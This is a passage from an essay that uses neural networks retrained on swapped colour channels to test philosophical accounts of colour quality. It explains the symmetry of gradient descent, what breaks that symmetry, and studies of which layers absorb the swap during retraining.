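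With a single frozen network, a researcher can make the swap visible by putting the features from before and after it into one table instead of comparing two tables. The swapped tomato, at (0.2, 0.9), is then 0.14 from the original blueberry and 0.99 from the original tomato. So the tomato now causes a state in a different place, as it did for the men in the goggles.

### Should a colour's place include the readout?

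Distances alone cannot distinguish the mirror-image places in this example, but the readout gives them opposite scores. A relational theorist could therefore define a state's place partly by its effect on the readout, which would suit a short-arm functionalist. The state (0.9, 0.2) would then be the one that scores 0.7, and its mirror image the one that scores −0.7.

But a programmer could change the readout from (1, −1) to (−1, 1) without changing any feature vector. On this proposal, the places of the states would then change, and so would their colour qualities. The goggles experiment makes that hard to accept in the case of people. After Knoepfler and Grush learned to pick up the green block on request, the same colour state guided a different response, but the block still looked red to them.

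A network can also have more than one readout. Suppose a classifier and a reconstructor both used SigLIP2's features, and someone swapped the encoder's red and blue inputs but adjusted only the classifier to compensate. The classifier would label the tomato correctly, while the reconstructor would show it as blue. A theorist who includes readouts in a colour's place has to say which readout counts, and why.

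Even a single readout may not be enough to determine which place is red. A classifier outputs a list of scores, and the score in position 412, for example, stands for tomatoes only because of the images and labels that people used in training. If someone mirrored the features, adjusted the readout and reordered the outputs to match, all the internal relations would stay the same. The theorist can identify the tomato output only by referring to tomatoes, which again relies on something outside the network.

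The theorist may not need the readout if the features are lopsided enough. A researcher could test this by applying Kawakita's unsupervised alignment to SigLIP2's features for many photographs and for copies of them with red and blue swapped. The distances between features would distinguish red from blue if the best pairing matched each photograph with itself, but not if it matched each photograph with its swapped copy.

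## Networks retrained on permuted colour channels

Further training can adapt a network that learned on ordinary images to swapped colour channels. This training has to correct weights that were fitted to the old channel order. A network trained from scratch on swapped channels starts from random weights and has never received the old order. Both networks can end up giving the right labels, but their internal states can differ.

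### Reversing the weights with the pixel

Swapping both a pixel's red and blue values and a first-layer unit's red and blue weights leaves the unit's weighted sum unchanged. The table shows this for the tomato pixel and a unit with weights of 0.5 for red, −0.3 for green and 0.1 for blue. In the last row, only the pixel's values are swapped.

| Pixel | Weights | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| (200, 40, 30) | (0.5, −0.3, 0.1) | 100 − 12 + 3 = 91 |
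| (30, 40, 200) | (0.1, −0.3, 0.5) | 3 − 12 + 100 = 91 |
| (30, 40, 200) | (0.5, −0.3, 0.1) | 15 − 12 + 20 = 23 |

The weights can match any other reordering in the same way. Let x be a pixel's three values, W the table of first-layer weights, and P the matrix that reorders the channels. The transpose Pᵀ puts them back in order, so

(WPᵀ)(Px) = W(PᵀP)x = Wx.

Later layers receive the image only through these sums, so all their states and the network's answer stay the same. In a convolutional network, each first-layer unit covers a small patch of pixels. A unit with a three-by-three patch has 27 weights, three for each pixel, and each set of three needs the same reordering.

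So for every network that works on ordinary images, there is another that works exactly as well on images with swapped colour channels. *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing*, by Anurag Dwarakanath and colleagues, makes this point but adds that training might not find the reordered weights. A symmetry in the training process largely resolves this doubt.

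### Retracing a training run

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, measures how wrong the network's answers are (the *loss*) and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Suppose one network trains on ordinary images. A second network starts with the same weights, except that the red and blue weights in its first layer are swapped. It trains on the same images in the same order, but with their red and blue channels swapped.

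At the first step, both networks compute the same sums, so they give the same answers and have the same loss. Let e be the rate at which the loss rises as one first-layer sum rises. Each weight contributes to that sum in proportion to its channel's value, so with a step size of η, gradient descent changes the unit's weights from w to

w − ηex.

If ηe is 0.001, the first network subtracts (0.2, 0.04, 0.03) from (0.5, −0.3, 0.1) and gets (0.3, −0.34, 0.07). The second subtracts (0.03, 0.04, 0.2) from (0.1, −0.3, 0.5) and gets (0.07, −0.34, 0.3). These are the same three numbers in reverse order, so the tomato now gives a sum of 48.5 in both networks. The later layers receive identical signals, so they make identical changes. The two networks are therefore related in the same way at the start of the second step and every step after it.

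Programmers don't normally match the starting weights like this, but they usually have the computer draw each layer's weights independently from one distribution. A unit is then exactly as likely to start with (0.1, −0.3, 0.5) as with (0.5, −0.3, 0.1), so every possible run on ordinary images has an equally probable counterpart on swapped images, which goes through the same later states. Over many runs, the two sets of trained networks have the same distribution, apart from the order of their first-layer weights. If 2% of the networks trained on ordinary images developed a fifth-layer unit that responded only to ripe fruit, 2% of those trained on swapped images would too.

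Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, proved a more general theorem. They call a training algorithm equivariant under a transformation if applying it to all the training and test inputs leaves the distribution of predictions unchanged. Their theorem requires three things:

- Some change to the weights compensates for the transformation.
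- Each training step preserves the match between the two networks.
- The starting weights have the same distribution after the compensating change. Only the first layer has to meet this condition.

Li and colleagues applied the theorem to fully connected networks, in which every first-layer unit receives every pixel. Such a network learns just as well from images whose pixels have all been rearranged in the same way. A convolutional network doesn't, because it relies on which pixels are neighbours. But the proof uses full connection only for the theorem's first condition. A convolutional network also meets that condition for channel permutations, because it has separate weights for red, green and blue at each position.

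The theorem extends to momentum, to random batches of images and to Adam, a training method that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (2026) gives conditions for a similar symmetry among a network's hidden units. For example, Adam's running averages must start at zero, and interchangeable weights must share settings such as the learning rate. The same conditions apply to the three colour channels.

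For gradient descent without Adam's separate step sizes, the theorem also covers any rotation of the three colour values, provided the starting weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero, because that distribution is the same in every direction. One such rotation subtracts each value from twice the pixel's average, which turns the tomato pixel (200, 40, 30) into (−20, 140, 150). An image file can't store −20, but a network can take it as input. This rotation leaves greys unchanged and turns every hue by 180 degrees, which no channel permutation can do. So a network trained from scratch in a world seen through lenses like those of Block's traveller could also end up with the usual distribution of later states.

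### What breaks the symmetry

The derivation requires the training procedure to treat all three channels alike, but the channels can differ. *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (2019) describes networks trained on a single channel of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Those trained on only the red channel did worst, perhaps because it carries less information. The symmetry still holds, because permuting the channels moves each channel's information with it.

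Normalisation often breaks the symmetry. Before training, programs usually subtract a fixed average from each channel and divide by a fixed measure of its spread. For CIFAR-10, *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) uses averages of 0.507, 0.486 and 0.441 and spreads of 0.267, 0.256 and 0.276, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. If a programmer swaps red and blue but not these constants, the tomato's normalised values are no longer a reordering of the original ones.

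| Treatment of the tomato pixel | Values that reach the network |
|---|---|
| Normalised, no swap | (1.04, −1.29, −1.17) |
| Red and blue swapped, constants swapped too | (−1.17, −1.29, 1.04) |
| Red and blue swapped, constants in the old order | (−1.46, −1.29, 1.24) |

The difference is small, and a network could compensate for most of it with slightly different weights. But those weights would not be a reordering of the original ones, so the two sets of runs would no longer match exactly.

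Many programs also turn some of the training images grey at random, to make the network rely less on colour. The usual formula adds 0.299 of the red value, 0.587 of the green and 0.114 of the blue, roughly in line with how bright each looks to people. This gives the ordinary tomato a grey of 87 but the swapped tomato a grey of 55. Random changes in saturation cause the same problem if the program makes them by mixing each pixel with its grey version. A programmer can avoid these problems by permuting the channels after every other step of image processing.

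Converting the images to another colour space recombines the three colour values instead of reordering them. *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet* (2016) compared several colour spaces and found that RGB worked best. A network trained on Lab values had not improved on its initial loss after 10,000 steps.

### Six channel orders in practice

Dwarakanath and colleagues retrained networks on all six channel orders as a way to find programming errors. It is hard to test a classifier's code by checking its answers, since even a correct program makes some mistakes. But if reordering the channels in both the training and the test images changes the results a lot, the code probably has an error.

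They first checked that correct programs passed this test, using four types of network: ResNet, AlexNet, VGGNet and NIN.

| Network | Images | Largest spread in test loss |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 4.8 |
| ResNet | House numbers (SVHN) | 1.4 |
| ResNet | Kaggle digits | 1.1 |
| ResNet | Kaggle fruits | 0.8 |
| AlexNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.3 |
| NIN | CIFAR-10 | 0.2 |
| VGGNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 |

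The researchers recorded the test loss at intervals during training and calculated its standard deviation across the six channel orders each time. The table gives the largest of these standard deviations for each network and dataset, so its figures are not percentages or differences in accuracy.

The loss was cross-entropy, which is high when a network gives the correct class a low probability. With natural logarithms, a network that gives ten classes equal probabilities has a cross-entropy of about 2.3. A standard deviation of 4.8 is therefore large, but it may reflect a brief instability during training and doesn't show how far apart the six ResNets were at the end. Dwarakanath and colleagues counted only spreads above 9 as signs of a bug. When they planted 16 bugs in the ResNet program, reordering the channels exposed four of them, with spreads of at least 9.6.

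They used a fixed random seed so that reruns would start from the same weights, and they trained the networks on ordinary processors because graphics processors gave varying results even with a fixed seed. By the symmetry argument, each swapped run then corresponds to a run on ordinary images in which the first-layer weights start in a different order. We should therefore expect some spread, as between ordinary runs that start from different weights. To save time, they used only a tenth of CIFAR-10, but each ResNet run still took about ten hours.

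The experiment compared the networks' losses, not their internal states. Two networks can have the same loss but use different features, so the argument that later states match depends on the derivation. Nobody seems to have replicated the experiment. *Testing Deep Learning Models for Image Analysis Using Object-Relevant Metamorphic Relations* (2019) describes it but notes that the method requires retraining, so it can't test a network that has already been trained.

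### No inversion after training from scratch

Suppose a network trained from scratch on swapped channels receives a picture of a ripe tomato. Its later states are of the same kind as those of a normally trained network. If networks have colour qualities at all, the state the tomato causes has the quality of red on a relational account, because it has the usual relations to the states for oranges and lawns. It also has that quality on a tracking account, because red things caused this state throughout training. An intrinsic account that assigns the quality to a later state gives no reason to think otherwise.

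The colours would be inverted only if a colour's quality depended on its input channel, so that whatever arrived on the first channel had the quality of red. This is hard to believe, because VGG16 receives blue first, and that doesn't seem to be a reason to think its colours are inverted relative to those of a network that receives red first.

The match is statistical, so two particular networks may differ in their later states. But two networks trained on ordinary images from different random starting weights differ in the same way, so the swap adds no reason to suspect an inversion. A man with exchanged cone pigments would be in a similar position if his brain learned its wiring entirely from the signals it received.

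The relational and tracking accounts agree here because the swap is in the sensor. Suppose instead that the same image files came from ordinary cameras on a planet where the colours of red and blue things were swapped, which requires neutral light for the files to match. Training would produce the same network. On a relational account based on internal similarities, the network's state in response to a tomato would still have the quality of red, but on a tracking account it would have the quality of blue, because tomatoes on that planet are blue.

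### Two ways to repair a trained network

After a network has learned from ordinary images, its weights are no longer equally likely in either channel order, so the symmetry argument doesn't apply to continued training. More than one part of the network can adapt to a swap.

In an *early repair*, retraining swaps the first layer's red and blue weights. This has the same effect as putting the traveller's lenses in front of the network, so every later layer returns to its old states.

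In a *late repair*, the first layer stays the same and later layers adjust to the altered signals. Suppose the first layer has one unit with weights (0.5, 0, −0.5), which responds to inputs with more red than blue, and another with weights (−0.5, 0, 0.5), which responds to inputs with more blue than red. After the swap, each unit responds as the other used to. The second layer can compensate by exchanging the weights it applies to these two units.

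The adjustment could even wait until the readout. Allakhverdov and colleagues found that one orthogonal matrix Q turns SigLIP2's features for ordinary photographs into its features for swapped ones, at least approximately. A readout with weights w could then compensate by changing to Qw, because

(Qw)·(Qf) = w·f.

An early repair is simple to describe but may be hard for training to reach. If a unit's weights move in a straight line from (0.5, −0.3, 0.1) to (0.1, −0.3, 0.5), they are (0.3, −0.3, 0.3) at the halfway point. A red tomato and its blue counterpart then both give a sum of 57, so the unit can't distinguish them. If every unit took this straight path at the same pace, the network would temporarily be unable to tell red from blue. This would partly match Bill Brewer's suggestion that colours might "seep out" of the traveller's experience for a time. Gradient descent need not take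 a straight path, and the units could change at different times, but the temporary loss of colour information might favour a later repair.

Researchers can test what each route can achieve by *freezing* layers (keeping their weights fixed during training). If only the first layer can change, any recovery must come from an early repair, and if only the first layer is frozen, it must come from later layers. Neither test shows which route the network takes when all its layers can change. To find out, researchers could compare the states that a swapped picture of a red tomato causes with those that ordinary pictures of red and blue tomatoes caused before the swap. In the table, "red" means the state matches the old state for a red tomato, and "blue" means it matches the old state for a blue one.

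| Part of the network | No repair | Early repair | Late repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | Blue | Red | Blue |
| Middle layers | Blue | Red | Blue |
| Last layers | Blue | Red | Red |

The comparison has to use the feature vectors themselves, because measures such as CKA can miss a swap.

### Which layers absorb a change in the input

The most systematic freezing experiments come from Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*. To help explain their results, they proved that if an invertible matrix transforms all the inputs to a two-layer network while the correct answers stay the same, some set of first-layer weights restores the original performance exactly. A channel permutation is an invertible matrix, so the proof covers it.

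Changing only the last layer may not be enough, because the first layer may discard information that the last layer needs. Many networks use units that output zero whenever the weighted sum of their inputs is negative. Suppose a network has to measure how much more red than blue a pixel contains, and its only first-layer unit has weights (1, 0, −1). A tomato pixel of (200, 40, 30) gives 170 and a brick pixel of (150, 70, 50) gives 100. Swapping the red and blue channels changes these sums to −170 and −100, so both outputs are zero and no last layer can distinguish the two pixels. Changing the first-layer weights to (−1, 0, 1) restores both numbers. A larger network would probably already have a second unit with those weights, which would preserve the difference.

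In their first experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10, then adapted it to corrupted versions of the images by retraining one block of layers at a time, using about 1,000 labelled examples for each kind of corruption. Retraining only the first block worked best, beating retraining the whole network by almost three percentage points on average. But when they reversed the numbering of the labels and left the images unchanged, retraining only the last layer worked best.

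In a further test, they added random noise to the weights of one part of a trained network and then retrained different parts. The table gives the resulting accuracy on ordinary images.

| Part retrained | Noise in the first block | Noise in the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| First block | 92.5% | 37.4% |
| Second block | 68.8% | 61.0% |
| Third block | 48.0% | 92.0% |
| Last layer | 33.7% | 91.8% |
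| Everything | 87.8% | 91.3% |

When the noise was in the first block, retraining helped less the further it was from the damage. A channel swap also acts at the input, so these results suggest that retraining early layers should work best. But a swap rearranges information that random noise would destroy, so later layers might be able to use it more easily.

The advantage of retraining only the first block over retraining the whole network also depends on having little data, and it shrank as Lee and colleagues supplied more images. They explain that a network retrained on few new examples can fit them too closely and forget what it had learned.

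The researchers also tried adapting networks without labels, which is closer to wearing colour goggles without being corrected. The method makes the network's predictions for each new picture more definite. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 67.8% without adaptation, 69.7% when the whole network could change and 75.5% when only the first two layers could. On corrupted ImageNet images, it was 46.5% without adaptation and 49.0% when only the first block could change, but it fell to 1.8% when the whole network could. A colour swap could be harder to repair this way, because the method would do little to change a network that already classifies a swapped orange as a plum with high confidence.

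Two papers offer some evidence of what happens when the early layers are not frozen. *Visualizing Transfer Learning* (2020) describes a network trained on ImageNet and then on a collection of celebrity portraits. Its lower layers mostly kept their patterns, and the main change was in which colours they responded to most strongly. This shows that continued training can change how early layers respond to colour. But in *An analysis of the transfer learning of convolutional neural networks* (2020), continued training on paintings hardly changed the low-level layers. The colours did not change in one consistent way in either case, as they do in a channel swap.

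*Efficient Adaptation of Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation in Space Applications* (2025) reports that, on images of the Moon, retraining the early layers helped most, followed by the last layers and then the middle ones.

In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026) studied five models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. After each of several changes to the models' surroundings, they retrained each part of a model separately and measured how far that part's weights moved relative to their size. When the images had a warm tint, less saturation and some noise, the weights in the part that processes images moved most in all five models. When the researchers reworded the instructions, the weights in the language part moved most.

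This supports repair near the source of a change, but it doesn't show which of the image encoder's many layers adapted. Syed and colleagues also warn that a large part can change a lot to compensate for errors that arise elsewhere. When they combined all the changes, putting the whole training budget into the part that mattered most worked worse than spreading it evenly. In one model, the success rate was 56.1% with the concentrated budget, 62.4% with the even one, and 73.4% when the budget was divided according to estimated need.

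Nobody seems to have run these tests with a fixed channel permutation. The closest study is probably *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition* (2020), which continued training an ImageNet network while switching the channels at random. Training on many channel orders encourages a network to ignore colour, whereas a network trained on a single new order can relearn what each colour indicates. The experiment would take little compute compared with training a large network, since a researcher would only have to swap two channels, freeze different layers in turn and record the internal states.

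### Different verdicts at different layers

If retraining undoes the swap in the network's early layers, the accounts agree. The swapped picture of the tomato again causes the later states that an ordinary picture did, and these have the same nature, relations and external cause as before. If retraining undoes the swap only in a late layer, the states are restored from that layer onwards, but in the middle layers a red tomato still causes the state that blue things used to cause.

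| Account | Middle-layer state for a red tomato after late repair |
|---|---|
| Relational, based on internal similarities | Blue |
| Intrinsic | Blue |
| Tracking, typical circumstances | Red, once red things have become its usual cause |
| Tracking, by the original training | Blue, so the state misrepresents the tomato |

The relational verdict assumes that the similarities in the middle layers are asymmetric enough to distinguish red from blue. If they aren't, the tomato's position among them could be either red's or blue's.

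The middle layers are much like the traveller after fifty years on Inverted Earth. Their states and the relations among them are unchanged, but each state has a new external cause. The last layers have had to adapt, whereas the traveller's brain never did because the inhabitants of Inverted Earth also swap their colour words.

All four accounts assign red to the last layers, where the repair has restored the old states. A relational or intrinsic theorist must therefore say which layer carries the colour quality before saying whether a late repair restores red. The typical-circumstances version of the tracking account assigns red to every layer, so its defenders don't have to choose one. But it implies that the quality of a middle-layer state changes even if continued training never altered the layers that produce it.

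A tracking theorist who relies on history faces a further problem. Dretske could separate what the senses evolved to indicate from what an animal later learns. In a network, the same training procedure takes the place of both evolution and learning, so it isn't obvious why the original training should fix what a state represents while continued training can't change it. If continued training can change it, the theorist has to say whether a frozen layer gets a new function even though its own weights stayed the same.

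The men in the colour goggles learned to pick the right blocks while the colours still looked wrong, so their repair, if they made one, seems to have been late. A retrained classifier would label the tomato correctly whether its repair was early or late, so its labels would not show which had happened. A researcher could find out with a second network, trained before the swap to reconstruct pictures from the classifier's middle-layer features. This network would produce a red tomato if the repair was early and a blue one if it was late. The picture would show which of the old states the tomato now causes, but the accounts would still disagree about that state's quality.
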